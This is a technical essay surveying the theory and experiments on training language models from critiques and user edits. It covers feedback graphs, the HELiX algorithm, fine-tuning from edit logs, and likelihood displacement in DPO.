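The right kind of information limits regret. *Entropic Regret I* uses an idea it credits to the theorists Russo and Van Roy. For a certain learning algorithm, one can prove that whenever the expected loss in an episode is large, the expected information gained about the environment is large too. The total information gained can't exceed the initial uncertainty about the environment, so the total loss is also limited.

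*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, argues that extra bits can even hinder learning. A loss computed on every token mostly teaches the model to predict details that don't affect success, and these drown out the few that do. A score provides very few bits, but all of them concern the task. The essay points out that supervised training on a model's own successful answers supplies many more bits than reinforcement learning from scores, yet works less well. It also accepts that the few bits in a score can only adjust a model that is already close to solving the task.

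This objection applies more to training on long target texts than to critiques, since a critique can be short and entirely about the task. *Imitation Learning from Language Feedback*, an early paper arguing for training on critiques, claimed that language "conveys more bits of information" than a comparison, but acknowledged that its experiments had not shown any gain in sample efficiency. To predict such a gain, a theory has to describe what a critique implies about responses the model didn't give.

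### Critiques that cover a class of responses

The feedback graphs introduced earlier are one such description. In *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs*, Alon, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2015) draw an arrow from response $i$ to response $j$ if giving $i$ also reveals the value of $j$. A critique that faults a whole class of responses corresponds to arrows that start at the model's response and point to every other response in the class.

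The key quantity is the graph's *independence number* $\alpha$, the size of the largest set of responses with no arrows between them. (It has nothing to do with the $\alpha$ that measured the quality of edits.) If feedback always reveals at least the value of the response given, then over a long enough run the best achievable regret is, up to logarithmic factors,

$$\sqrt{\alpha T}.$$

Under bandit feedback $\alpha$ equals the number of responses $K$, and under full information it is 1.

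Suppose a model can give 1,000 responses to a prompt, and they fall into 10 classes of 100 according to their main flaw. A score reveals the value of one response, while a critique that names the flaw and explains how serious it is reveals the value of all 100 responses in that class. Any two responses in the same class are joined, so the largest set of unjoined responses has one from each class, and $\alpha$ is 10.

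Ignoring constants and most logarithms, a learner needs about 400,000 rounds to bring average regret down to 0.05 with scores, about 4,000 with critiques, and about 2,800 with full information. Critiques bring the learner most of the way to full information because they make the 1,000 responses behave like 10, even though naming one of 10 classes takes at most 3.3 bits.

Some responses may be worth giving for the critique they attract. Suppose one of the 1,000 responses is bad but leads the critic to explain the merits of all the others, while each of the others reveals only its own value. Those 999 responses are unjoined, so over a million rounds $\sqrt{\alpha T}$ is about 31,600. A learner that occasionally gives the revealing response can hold its regret to about $T^{2/3}$, or 10,000, again ignoring constants and logarithms. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because researchers had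 proved that $\sqrt{\alpha T}$ is the best possible rate only for $T$ larger than $\alpha^3$, which here is about a billion. *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (Kocák and Carpentier, 2023) points out this limit and gives the correct rate for a run of any length.

Gaps in a critic's coverage can matter more than the average coverage. If the feedback never reveals the value of some response, regret can grow in proportion to $T$, because the learner can't find out whether that response is the best one. Covering a class of responses only occasionally does less harm than never covering it. *Learning on the Edge* (2022) studies graphs whose arrows appear only with some probability. If nine of 10 options always reveal their own value and the tenth does so only once in 100 tries, a simple algorithm guarantees regret of about $\sqrt{1{,}000\,T}$, as if there were 1,000 options, but a more careful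 one guarantees about $\sqrt{110\,T}$.

The learner may also need to know what the critic would have written about responses it didn't give. The algorithm of Alon and colleagues divides each value it observes by the probability of observing it, so that responses the critic rarely covers are not underweighted. That probability depends on which other responses would have revealed the same value. *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs Without the Graphs* (2016) proves that if the learner never sees the whole graph and values can change arbitrarily between rounds, regret can be as high as $\sqrt{KT}$ even when $\alpha$ is small. If each response's value only fluctuates around a fixed average, the learner can average what it sees and still achieve the $\sqrt{\alpha T}$ rate. A reader with stable tastes is closer to the second case.

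But real critiques rarely fit a feedback graph exactly. "The date is wrong" sets an upper bound on the value of every summary with that date, but it doesn't determine their exact values, because some of them also leave out the ferry. A more flexible theory would treat a critique as evidence against some explanations of what the reader wants, without assigning a value to any response.

### Hypotheses and the verifier

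*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of this kind. In each round, the learner gives a response $a$ and receives a text $o$, but never sees the reward that the response earns.

The learner works with *hypotheses*. A hypothesis $\eta$ describes the task in enough detail to determine the reward $r_\eta(a)$ of every response $a$ and the feedback $f_\eta(a)$ it would receive. One hypothesis about the bridge summary might be that the reader wants correct dates and practical alternatives and doesn't care about length.

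The theory makes three assumptions:

- **Known rewards.** Given any hypothesis, the learner can work out how good each response would be if it were true. One of the hypotheses is in fact true.
- **A hypothesis verifier.** The learner can check whether a hypothesis is consistent with the feedback it received. The verifier returns a loss $\ell(a,o,\eta)$ between 0 and 1, where 0 means consistent.
- **Unbiased feedback.** If a hypothesis is true, no other hypothesis has a lower verifier loss on average over the feedback.

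The learner doesn't need to predict what the critic will write. It only needs to recognise a contradiction afterwards, which is much easier.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the verifier with a coin whose probability of heads is 0, 0.1 or 0.5. The learner guesses heads, and the reply is "match". The verifier gives the hypothesis of 0 a loss of 1, because heads would have been impossible, and doesn't penalize the other two. Passing the verifier means only that nothing has contradicted a hypothesis yet, not that it is true. If the reply added that the coin seems to favour tails, a good verifier could also count that against 0.5.

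### The transfer eluder dimension

Xu and colleagues adapt the eluder dimension, a quantity from bandit theory, to measure how quickly feedback reveals the rewards. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (Li, Foster and colleagues, 2021) describes it informally as the length of the longest sequence of points, chosen by an adversary, that one must observe to estimate a function accurately at any other point. If the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features, the eluder dimension is roughly $d$, because about $d$ well-chosen observations determine the weights.

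The *transfer eluder dimension* asks the same question about a learner that observes feedback and has to infer rewards. Suppose the learner has already tried responses $a_1,\dots,a_n$ and is considering a new response $a$. The new response is *independent* of the earlier ones at scale $\varepsilon$ if there are two hypotheses $\eta$ and $\eta'$ such that

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbb E_{o\sim f_{\eta'}(a_i)}\big[\ell(a_i,o,\eta)\big]-\ell^{\min}_{\eta'}(a_i)\Big)\le\varepsilon^2
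\quad\text{but}\quad
|r_\eta(a)-r_{\eta'}(a)|>\varepsilon.$$

The left-hand condition means that if $\eta'$ were true, the feedback so far would be little evidence against $\eta$. The term $\ell^{\min}_{\eta'}$ is the lowest average loss any hypothesis can achieve, so noise that affects every hypothesis equally cancels out. The right-hand condition means that the two hypotheses still give the new response different values.

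The dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which each response is independent of all those before it, at some common scale no smaller than $\varepsilon$. If the dimension is small, the learner soon runs out of responses whose value could differ much from what it expects. If the feedback is random text, it never provides evidence against either of two conflicting hypotheses, and the dimension is infinite.

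### Ten options and five steps

Xu and colleagues compare four kinds of feedback on a reasoning problem. The learner has to find a hidden solution of $L$ steps with $S$ options for each step, and earns a reward of 1 only if every step is right. With 10 options and five steps, there are 100,000 possible solutions.

The table gives the order of the transfer eluder dimension for each kind of feedback. The last column shows how much information feedback on a random first attempt carries about the right solution, if all solutions are equally likely.

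| Feedback | Dimension | 10 options, 5 steps | Bits from first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score: whether every step is right | $S^L$ | 100,000 | 0.0002 |
| Place of the first error | $SL$ | 50 | 0.5 |
| Place of the first error and its correction | $L$ | 5 | 3.7 |
| Full solution | 1 | 1 | 16.6 |

A direct count gives similar numbers. A learner that sees only scores rules out one solution per failed attempt, so it may fail 99,999 times. If the critic points to the first error, the learner knows that everything before it is right and that the option it chose there is wrong. It can fail at most nine times at each step, or 45 times in all. If the critic also corrects the error, each failure settles at least one more step, so the learner fails at most five times. After seeing the full solution, it needn't fail again.

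The advantage of a critique over a score grows rapidly as problems get longer. With 10 steps, the dimension is 10 billion for scores but only 100 for critiques that locate the first error. The learner can use these critiques to solve the steps one at a time, but with only a score it has to get them all right at once.

This gap depends mainly on how much information the feedback carries about the solution, and little on its length. Pointing to one of five steps takes one digit and gives about half a bit, while a score that is almost certain to be "wrong" gives almost none. The full solution might fill a page, but it can provide at most 16.6 bits, which is enough to identify one solution among 100,000.

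The example is simpler than most real tasks because it has one right solution and the critic always finds the first error. Many theorems can be proved in several ways, so a step that looks wrong compared with one solution may be the start of another. The critic must also check every step, which may be much harder than checking the final answer. The dimension is also based on the assumption that the learner can use whatever it is told. In later experiments, some trained models learned more from critiques than from full solutions, the reverse of the order in the table.

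### Feedback that includes the reward

Xu and colleagues prove that *discriminative* feedback can't make the problem harder than learning from rewards, as measured by these dimensions. Feedback is discriminative if any hypothesis that is wrong about rewards also incurs extra verifier loss. Formally, for the true hypothesis $\eta$ and any other hypothesis $\eta'$, the squared difference $|r_\eta(a)-r_{\eta'}(a)|^2$ must be at most a constant $C_F$ times the extra verifier loss that $\eta'$ incurs on average. A critique that ends with a score normally satisfies this condition, because a hypothesis that predicts the wrong score incurs extra loss. With the verifier loss scaled by $C_F$, the transfer eluder dimension is then no larger than the ordinary eluder dimension for learning from rewards.

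The proof starts with any sequence of responses that are independent under the feedback. For each response, two hypotheses fit the feedback on the earlier responses but disagree about the next reward. Since the feedback reveals disagreements about rewards, the two hypotheses must also nearly agree on the rewards of all the earlier responses. The sequence is therefore also independent under rewards, so it can't be longer than the longest sequence that is independent under rewards.

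Expert demonstrations and comparisons between responses are generally not discriminative. As in the earlier example of three replies, a demonstration may not reveal the value of the learner's own response. A critic can easily provide the guarantee by adding a verdict to the critique.

### The HELiX algorithm

Xu and colleagues also give an algorithm, HELiX, that learns from feedback of this kind. In each round it does the following:

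1. It keeps the hypotheses whose average verifier loss so far is close to the lowest, and discards the rest permanently.
2. It checks whether some response is best under every remaining hypothesis. If so, it gives that response.
3. Otherwise, it finds the hypothesis and response that together promise the highest reward, and gives that response.

The last step is a standard way to explore. The learner either earns the high reward that the hypothesis predicts or receives feedback that may show the hypothesis is wrong.

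If $d$ is the transfer eluder dimension and $N$ the number of meaningfully different hypotheses, the regret of HELiX is at most of order

$$T^{3/4}\,(\log N)^{1/4}\,\sqrt{d},$$

up to further logarithmic factors. Average regret therefore shrinks as $T^{-1/4}$, and halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. At the usual $\sqrt T$ rate for bandits, it would take four times as many.

The slower rate comes from allowing for noise. The algorithm keeps every hypothesis whose total verifier loss is within $\beta$ of the minimum. While the true hypothesis remains in this set, the learner's regret in a round is at most the disagreement among the remaining hypotheses about the value of its response. Xu and colleagues show that this disagreement exceeds $\varepsilon$ in at most about $3\beta d/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, and adding up the disagreements gives regret of about $\sqrt{d\beta T}$. The noise in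 the verifier can total about $\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds, so $\beta$ must be about that large to keep the true hypothesis in the set, which gives $T^{3/4}$. With a verifier that uses squared errors on a quantity whose average is the reward, $\beta$ can stay nearly constant, and the rate improves to $\sqrt T$.

This general bound can be very loose. In the reasoning problem, when the feedback gives the location of the first error, the bound drops below the trivial limit of $T$ only after about 29,000 rounds, even ignoring constants and the further logarithms. Simple elimination fails at most 45 times in the same problem. It works because the critic in that example never errs, whereas the bound for HELiX also covers noisy critics.

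### Battleship and Minesweeper

A language model can't list every hypothesis, so Xu and colleagues approximated HELiX with prompts. At each turn, Claude Sonnet 3.5 proposed three hypotheses consistent with the game so far and a best move for each. It then scored every move under every hypothesis. If the same move scored highest under all three, the program played it. Otherwise, it played the move with the highest single score. In the baseline, the same model wrote out one line of reasoning and one move.

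In Battleship, the model had 20 turns to find and sink three hidden ships, and received replies such as a hit, a miss or the size of the ship. In Minesweeper, it had 20 turns to uncover every safe square. HELiX earned more total reward than the baseline in both games, by a large margin in Minesweeper, but used about four times as many tokens. Extra computation doesn't explain the whole gain, because a version without the check for agreement used even more tokens and earned less reward.

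These tests measure whether it helps to consider several explanations before acting, without any change to the model's weights. Every version received the same feedback, so the tests don't compare critiques with scores. The researchers also checked 10 games of Battleship by hand and found the true hypothesis among the model's proposals at about 96% of steps. That is encouraging, but the game's replies are always accurate, so the check is weak evidence of how a model would cope with a mistaken critic.

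### Biased critics

As with edits, a critic's random mistakes can average out, so the assumption of unbiased feedback excludes only systematic ones. Suppose a reader always complains that summaries without a stock closing phrase feel unfinished. The hypothesis that good summaries need this phrase will then fit the feedback better than the true hypothesis does, and HELiX will eventually discard the true one. More feedback from the same reader can't fix this, because HELiX never restores a discarded hypothesis.

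A misreading by the verifier can do the same harm as a mistake by the critic. For example, a language model used as the verifier might always take "this could be shorter" to mean that the content is wrong. Xu and colleagues show that if the true hypothesis has an average verifier loss up to $\Delta$ above the minimum, the guarantee worsens by an amount of order $\sqrt\Delta$ in every round. An error of 0.01 may thus worsen the guarantee by about 0.1 per round, before constants, and the amount doesn't shrink with time. Errors in working out rewards from a hypothesis are less dangerous because they worsen the guarantee in proportion to the error.

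Random text satisfies the assumption of unbiased feedback because it favours no hypothesis over the true one, yet it teaches nothing. The dimension covers whether the critic helps, since the assumption only concerns whether the critic misleads.

### Large dimensions and easy problems

HELiX is guaranteed to learn quickly when the transfer eluder dimension is small, but it can also learn quickly when the dimension is large. For example, if the critic names the best response immediately and the other responses could have any rewards, the dimension is unbounded because the learner never finds out those rewards. HELiX still solves the problem in one step, because every remaining hypothesis has the same best response.

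The ordinary eluder dimension has the same weakness, as an example from Li and colleagues helps to show. Suppose the responses are the numbers 1 to 1,000, and the reward is 1 for any number at or above an unknown threshold and 0 for any number below it. The eluder dimension is 1,000 because an adversary can present the numbers in ascending order and leave the learner unsure about each new one. Yet a learner that always answers 1,000 has no regret, because no answer earns a higher reward.

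Both dimensions measure how hard it is to learn the value of every response, but a learner only has to find a good one. Comparing the dimensions therefore doesn't prove that critiques are better than scores. We know the comparison holds in the reasoning problem because we can count the attempts directly. A learner that sees only scores needs about 50,000 attempts on average to find one solution among 100,000 possibilities. The size of the advantage on other tasks is still an open question. Xu and colleagues suggest looking for a measure based on how much the feedback reveals about the best response, like the bits in the last column of the table.

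### From eliminating hypotheses to training a network

HELiX keeps a list of hypotheses and can discard every one that contradicts a critique, however many responses that affects. A language model in training has no such list. A gradient step slightly changes its weights to make certain texts more or less likely, and the effect on other texts depends on how the network generalises. After one correction of a date, the model might learn to check dates against the source, or it might only learn to write "12 March".

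Lee and colleagues point out a more basic obstacle, which is that a free-form critique can't update the weights directly because it doesn't define a differentiable quantity. Developers first have to turn it into something else, such as a revision to imitate, and a proof about the critique need not hold for the result.

Song and colleagues show how this step can waste even perfect critiques. Suppose the model writes eight revisions after reading critiques, each with a 95% chance of being correct, and training compares each revision with the group's average score, as in GRPO. In about two-thirds of groups, all eight revisions are correct, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, even though it may still fail nearly every time without a critique. Better critiques make this happen more often. Song and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing the revisions with the average score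 of the model's first attempts.

Training on revisions is also difficult because the model writes them with the critique in view but has to answer without it in use. An exact correction would weight each revision by its probability without the critique divided by its probability with the critique. If each token in a 200-token revision is 5% less likely without the critique, this weight is about 0.00004. Most revisions would then have almost no effect on the update, and a few rare ones would dominate it. Song and colleagues got better results by dropping the weights, although the updates then no longer follow the exact gradient of the reward for first attempts.

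Lee and colleagues' method involves no training. A language model repeatedly edits a piece of text, such as a prompt or the written formula of a molecule, in response to accumulated critiques. They prove that if critiques reliably point towards improvement, the number of edits needed doesn't grow with the number of dimensions along which the text can vary, whereas it can grow exponentially for methods that use only scores. They present this idealised result as motivation, not as a guarantee for real text. In an experiment on designing drug-like molecules, the method needed on average 3.8 times fewer simulated binding tests than a specialised reinforcement learning method, according to Stanford AI Lab. The feedback included chemical properties and comparisons with known compounds, so part of the reduction may come from this information, which a score would not have contained.

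## Experiments on training with edited responses

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, prove separate guarantees for three ways to train a language model on a log of past user edits. They tested two of the three with simulated users.

### Three signals from one edit

Suppose a user changes "21 March" to "12 March" in the bridge summary and leaves the rest alone. The edited summary can be a target for SFT. It also forms a preference pair with the original for DPO.

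A third signal is the *edit cost*, the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements that turn the model's response into the user's version. In their experiments, Misra and colleagues divide this number by the length of the model's response. The original summary has 13 tokens, counting the full stop, so changing the date gives an edit cost of 1/13, or 0.08. Adding "; a free ferry will run meanwhile" as well would raise it to 8/13, or 0.62. The edit cost is a scalar rating, and lower is better.

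### The balance equation

Misra and colleagues look for a policy that keeps future edit costs low without moving too far from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model that wrote the original responses. If $c(x,y)$ is the average cost of editing response $y$, the ideal policy is

$$\pi_*(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{-c(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ plays the same role as in DPO.

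The proofs for SFT and DPO also need a description of the user. Let $q(y'\mid x,y)$ be the probability that the user turns $y$ into $y'$. Misra and colleagues assume a *balance equation*:

$$\frac{q(y'\mid x,y)}{q(y\mid x,y')}=\frac{\pi_*(y'\mid x)}{\pi_*(y\mid x)}.$$

If the ideal policy gives one summary a probability of 0.6 and another 0.2, the user must be three times as likely to change the second into the first as to do the reverse.

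The balance equation justifies using DPO on edits. When a log contains the responses $y$ and $y'$, either the model wrote $y$ and the user changed it to $y'$, or the reverse. Under this equation, the probability of the first case is $\sigma\big((c(x,y)-c(x,y'))/\beta\big)$. This is the Bradley–Terry model that DPO assumes, with edit cost in place of reward.

The equation is a strong assumption about users. A careful user who only improves responses violates it, because it requires some chance of the reverse edit whenever the ideal policy gives both the original and the edited response some probability. The user's behaviour also has to match the value of $\beta$. In an example from Misra and colleagues with one best response and any number of equally bad ones, the equation holds for a given user at only one value of $\beta$.

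### How far one round of edits goes

A further assumption is that the user has at least a probability $\gamma$ of turning any response the model writes into the best response in one edit. Bolder editors have a higher $\gamma$.

The proof measures the distance between two policies as the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of responses. The distance is 0 if the policies are identical and 1 if they have no responses in common. Misra and colleagues prove that editing shrinks the distance to the ideal policy:

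$$\text{distance after editing}\ \le\ (1-\gamma)\times\text{distance before editing}.$$

If the model starts at a distance of 0.8, the responses edited by a user with $\gamma=0.5$ are at a distance of at most 0.4. With $\gamma=0.1$, the limit is 0.72.

The proof of this *contraction lemma* compares the effect of user edits on responses from the model and from the ideal policy. Editing leaves the ideal policy unchanged, because under the balance equation the probability flowing from one response to another equals the probability flowing back. For both policies, editing moves a share $\gamma$ of the probability to the best response, regardless of where it started. This shared part cancels, so only the remaining $1-\gamma$ can preserve any difference between the policies.

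### Guarantees for SFT, DPO and learning from cost

With enough data, SFT closely reproduces the edited responses, but it gets no nearer to the ideal policy than they are. In the example, the guarantee for SFT stops improving at a distance of 0.4 or 0.72, however many edits the log contains. The earlier floor on regret came from edits that did some harm, but this one arises even if every edit is an improvement, as long as the edits are partial.

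A new round of edits can lower the floor. Misra and colleagues analyse an algorithm that trains on one batch of edits, shows users the new model's responses, and trains again on their edits. If sampling error is ignored, each round multiplies the distance by $1-\gamma$. Getting from 0.8 to 0.1 takes three rounds with $\gamma=0.5$ and 20 with $\gamma=0.1$. They prove that the algorithm's total regret grows as about $\sqrt T$, but they did not run the algorithm.

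The guarantee for DPO has no such floor, because DPO only needs to know which of two responses is better. It does require *coverage*, meaning that the log must contain pairs that reveal the errors a trained policy would make on its own responses. If training leads the model to write bullet points and no pair in the log contains any, the log can't be used to check whether the model ranks responses with bullet points correctly. The number of edits required also grows roughly exponentially with how far the trained policy may drift from the reference.

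Coverage in a real log probably depends on how boldly people edit, because a timid user's edits stay close to the model's responses. The bound for DPO doesn't contain $\gamma$, but this doesn't show that timid editing is harmless, since one step of the proof treats edited responses as if the user had drawn them from the ideal policy, whatever the model wrote.

Learning from cost means fitting a function that predicts the edit cost of any response, then using reinforcement learning to find responses with a low predicted cost. The guarantee for this method doesn't need the balance equation, but it requires a cost function with a small eluder dimension, such as a weighted sum of a few features, and a reference policy that gives good responses a reasonable probability. The algorithm has to assume the highest cost consistent with the data, so that it doesn't favour responses just because it has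 underestimated their cost. Misra and colleagues say that calculating this highest cost is impractical in general, and they left the method out of their experiments.

### The trial with simulated users

Misra and colleagues tested the other methods on summarising articles and writing emails from notes. The simulated user's preferences, such as "bullet points, parallel structure, brief", depended on the type of document. The model wasn't told the type or the preferences, so it had to infer both.

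Llama 3.1 8B wrote the responses and Qwen 3 32B played the user. A strong editor applied every preference for the type of document being edited, while a weak editor applied a random subset each time. The researchers collected from each editor 20,000 edits for summaries and 10,000 for emails. They tested every trained model for 200 rounds with a strong editor, and repeated the experiment with three random seeds.

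The table gives the average edit cost at test time, so lower is better.

| Method | Summaries, strong editor | Summaries, weak editor | Emails, strong editor | Emails, weak editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| DPO and SFT in one loss | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the three trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

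The SFT results fit the theory. On summaries, SFT cut the cost by over 40% with a strong editor but made almost no difference with a weak one. DPO did better than SFT with weak editors on both tasks, as the theory also suggests. But the theory doesn't explain why DPO did worse on summaries with a strong editor than with a weak one, or worse than no training at all.

Part of the problem was that the model, after training with DPO or the combined loss, tended to repeat text until it reached the limit of 1,000 tokens. For every method, the researchers cut a response off once it began repeating a stretch of 200 characters. The table therefore shows how these models perform with this fix, which a developer would also have to apply.

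The combined loss led to by far the least editing for summaries but gave no improvement for emails with a weak editor. Misra and colleagues suggest that the weight on the SFT term may have been wrong for that task. They chose it by how well the model predicted 200 held-out edits, which may be a poor guide to how much editing later responses need. Some of the model's remaining mistakes came from misjudging the document. In one case it wrote questions and answers for a reader who wanted an inquisitive tone with emojis, and in another it wrote ordinary prose for a reader who wanted questions and answers.

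The last row of the table shows a bandit algorithm that picks one of the three trained models in each round, based on their edit costs so far. It avoids committing to a method that doesn't suit the editor, but uses worse models in some of its 200 rounds. The overall pattern was similar when Llama 3.3 70B simulated the user at test time. For summaries with a strong editor, the edit cost was 0.49 with SFT, 0.97 with DPO and 0.18 with the combined loss.

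The trial shows that a model that learns from a simulated user's edits can greatly reduce the edits a similar simulated user makes later. It doesn't show how much faster a model learns from edits than from ratings, because the researchers didn't train a model on ratings or edit costs alone.

### Inferring a written preference

The tasks come from an earlier method that does not change the model's weights. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) ask a language model to explain each substantial edit as a short description of what the user wants, such as "bullet points and clear subheadings". The description is, in effect, a general critique. The program stores it, and when a similar document arrives, it retrieves the descriptions from the most similar past cases, merges them and adds the result to the prompt.

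GPT-4 played both the writer and the user. Over 200 rounds, the method reduced total editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. A writer given the true preferences from the start needed 86% less editing than the untrained writer for summaries and 94% less for emails, so the method missed much of the possible gain, especially for summaries.

When the program inferred one preference for all documents, summaries needed more editing than with no learning, because a style that suits a film review can be wrong for a news story. The method also did better than a version that put the raw edits into the prompt as examples, which is some evidence that stating the reason for an edit helps a model apply it elsewhere.

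Gao and colleagues also asked three people to edit 20 outputs according to preferences they were given. The editors changed an average of 211 tokens in outputs based on the learned preferences, compared with 98 in outputs based on the true ones. The test was small, and the preferences were still not the editors' own.

### Why DPO can lower both probabilities

A light edit gives DPO two nearly identical responses. DPO's loss depends only on their relative probability, so it can fall while both become less likely. For example, if the edited response and the original each start with a probability of 0.4 and training lowers them to 0.2 and 0.02, the edited response becomes ten times as likely as the original but half as likely as it was before training. The combined probability of all other responses rises from 0.2 to 0.78.

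In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term *likelihood displacement* for a fall in the preferred response's probability. They produced it by training on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

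This happens because of how a model represents words. It scores each possible next token by comparing the token's vector with a vector for the text so far, called the *hidden state*. Training on this pair moves the hidden state towards the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". The two words mean nearly the same thing, so subtracting one vector from the other cancels their shared negative meaning. The resulting vector can point towards unrelated words, or even towards "Yes".

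In longer responses, the hidden states at every token also matter. In the bridge example, the words "The council voted on" come before the edit, so DPO raises and lowers their probability by exactly the same amount, leaving no net change. *TAB-PO* (2026) points out that DPO therefore can't make these words more likely, even if the model is unsure of them. The words "March to close the bridge" come after the edit and appear in both versions, but DPO makes them more likely after "12" and less likely after "21". Because the model represents the two contexts almost identically, lowering the words' probability in one context also tends to lower it in the other.

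Razin and colleagues derive a score that predicts which pairs cause displacement. Let $H^+$ be the sum of the hidden states over the tokens of the preferred response, and $H^-$ the same sum for the rejected one. The score is

$$H^+\!\cdot H^- - \|H^+\|^2.$$

The first term reflects how much lowering the probability of the rejected response also lowers that of the preferred one, and the second reflects how much training on the preferred response raises its own probability. Displacement should be worse when the score is higher. The score sums the hidden states in each response, so pairs with a longer rejected response tend to score higher. This suggests that edits that cut text are riskier than edits that add it, although Razin and colleagues did not test user edits.

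They tested the score on two standard preference datasets by training models separately on pairs with low, middling and high scores. On one of them, UltraFeedback, the ranking by score matched the ranking by displacement exactly. The number of changed characters or words predicted displacement poorly, although earlier researchers had blamed it. A short edit is therefore not harmful in itself. But these datasets mostly pair responses written separately, so they are a limited test of training on thousands of one-word edits.

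Displacement can reverse the intended effect of training. Razin and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own responses. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. Training reduced the model's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that training on one preference pair changes the probability of similar responses in other pairs, and suggested this as a further cause of displacement. This could matter for edit logs, where the same phrase may be an improvement in one document and a fault in another.

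### Remedies for displacement

Adding an SFT term to the loss directly raises the probability of the preferred response. In the experiment on refusals, this prevented the drop. Misra and colleagues' combined loss also includes an SFT term, so avoiding displacement may be one reason it did so much better than DPO on summaries. They report only edit costs, not the probabilities needed to check this.

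The SFT term raised refusal rates, but filtering raised them much more. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, after adjusting for length. Filtering may be less practical for a developer with a log of light edits, because it could discard most of the log.

More recent methods keep every pair but don't treat all the tokens in it the same way. *TD-DPO* (2026) weights the tokens that differ between the two responses separately from those they share. *TAB-PO* further raises the probability of preferred tokens to which the model assigns low probability, including those before the first difference.

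In *GAW-PO*, Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) estimate whether lowering each rejected token's probability would also make the preferred response less likely, and penalize the token less if so. Their method scored 0.97 points higher than DPO on average across 11 benchmarks, and the advantage grew when they allowed the model to move further from its reference model. They used about 209,000 ordinary preference pairs, so the size of the gain with edited responses is unknown.

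### When small differences help

There is also a good argument for training on pairs that differ very little. Two separately written answers may differ in length, tone, layout and accuracy, and the preference label used in DPO doesn't show which of these the person cared about. If the two answers differ only in a date, the date must be the reason for the preference.

*Reducing Detail Hallucinations in Long-Context Regulatory Understanding via Targeted Preference Optimization* (2026) uses this idea to train models to get details in regulations right. Its rejected responses are copies of the preferred ones with a few details altered. The paper reports that training on these pairs leads to fewer errors of detail than training on ordinary pairs. It also proves that the update concentrates on the altered tokens, provided the effect on the shared tokens is small enough. If one token in a 200-token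 response differs, the effect on each shared token must be less than about 1/200 of the effect on the altered one.

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested minimal changes more directly. GPT-4 Turbo improved responses by Llama 3 8B while changing as little as possible. For comparison, it also wrote new answers to the same 32,000 prompts and, for another dataset, picked the better of two Llama responses.

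They also introduced a loss called APO-zero, which treats each response separately. With $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, the loss is

$$-\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)\big)+\sigma\big(r(x,y_l)\big).$$

Lowering the probability of the preferred response $y_w$ always makes the first term worse, so the loss favours raising that probability as well as widening the gap.

The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, on the June and August 2024 versions of a benchmark of hard questions. The model scored about 41% before training. Each figure comes from whichever of 18 checkpoints scored best on that benchmark, so all the figures are somewhat inflated.

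| Preferred response | SFT | DPO | APO-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal revision | +0.65 / +2.70 | +0.55 / +5.05 | +7.65 / +5.95 |
| Fresh answer by GPT-4 Turbo | +2.45 / +5.05 | −5.00 / −3.10 | −1.70 / −4.85 |
| Better of two responses by Llama | +0.65 / +4.20 | +4.00 / +5.20 | +4.65 / +5.35 |

Minimal revisions worked far better than fresh answers for both losses that use pairs. GPT-4 Turbo wrote both the revisions and the fresh answers, so the difference probably comes from how closely the preferred response kept to the original. Fresh answers did better with SFT, which doesn't use the original, so edits seem more useful in pairs and complete rewrites more useful as SFT targets.

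The choice of loss mattered a lot on the June questions but little on the August questions. With DPO, minimal revisions did no better on either version than choosing between two of the model's own responses. The extra information in a revision clearly helped only with APO-zero, and on the August questions it added only 0.6 points over the chosen responses.

These revisions also changed much more text than correcting a date would. On average, the two versions shared only 43% of the distinct tokens that appeared in either. Razin and colleagues' warning about very similar responses and this evidence for small contrasts may therefore apply to different degrees of similarity.

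APO-zero is meant for cases where the preferred response is better than what the model would normally write. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues give another version for cases where it isn't, which lowers the probability of both responses but lowers the rejected one's more. That version might suit a strong model whose users write less well than it does. Training with it on the minimal revisions, which were better than what the model would normally write, made the model worse.

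### Corrections that use facts the model lacks

An accurate correction can still teach the model to guess. Suppose the reader knows that the bridge repairs will cost 2 million euros and adds this to the summary, although the news report doesn't mention it. SFT then trains the model to produce a figure that isn't in its input. After many such corrections, the model may learn to include a cost in its summaries and make up a plausible one when the report doesn't give it.

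Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, found that doctors often make edits of this kind. They studied 30,000 notes that a commercial tool drafted from appointments and clinicians then edited, and they estimate that more than 45% of the notes contained at least one addition or change that the tool's input didn't support. Many of these edits may well be true, since a clinician may have examined the patient or spoken to a colleague.

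Real notes are confidential, so Jeong and colleagues used partly artificial data to measure the effect on training. Three small models drafted summaries of 5,821 hospital stays. GPT-5.5 then edited each draft to match the content and style of the summary a clinician had written. Nurse practitioners reviewed 25 of these edits and judged all of them reasonable.

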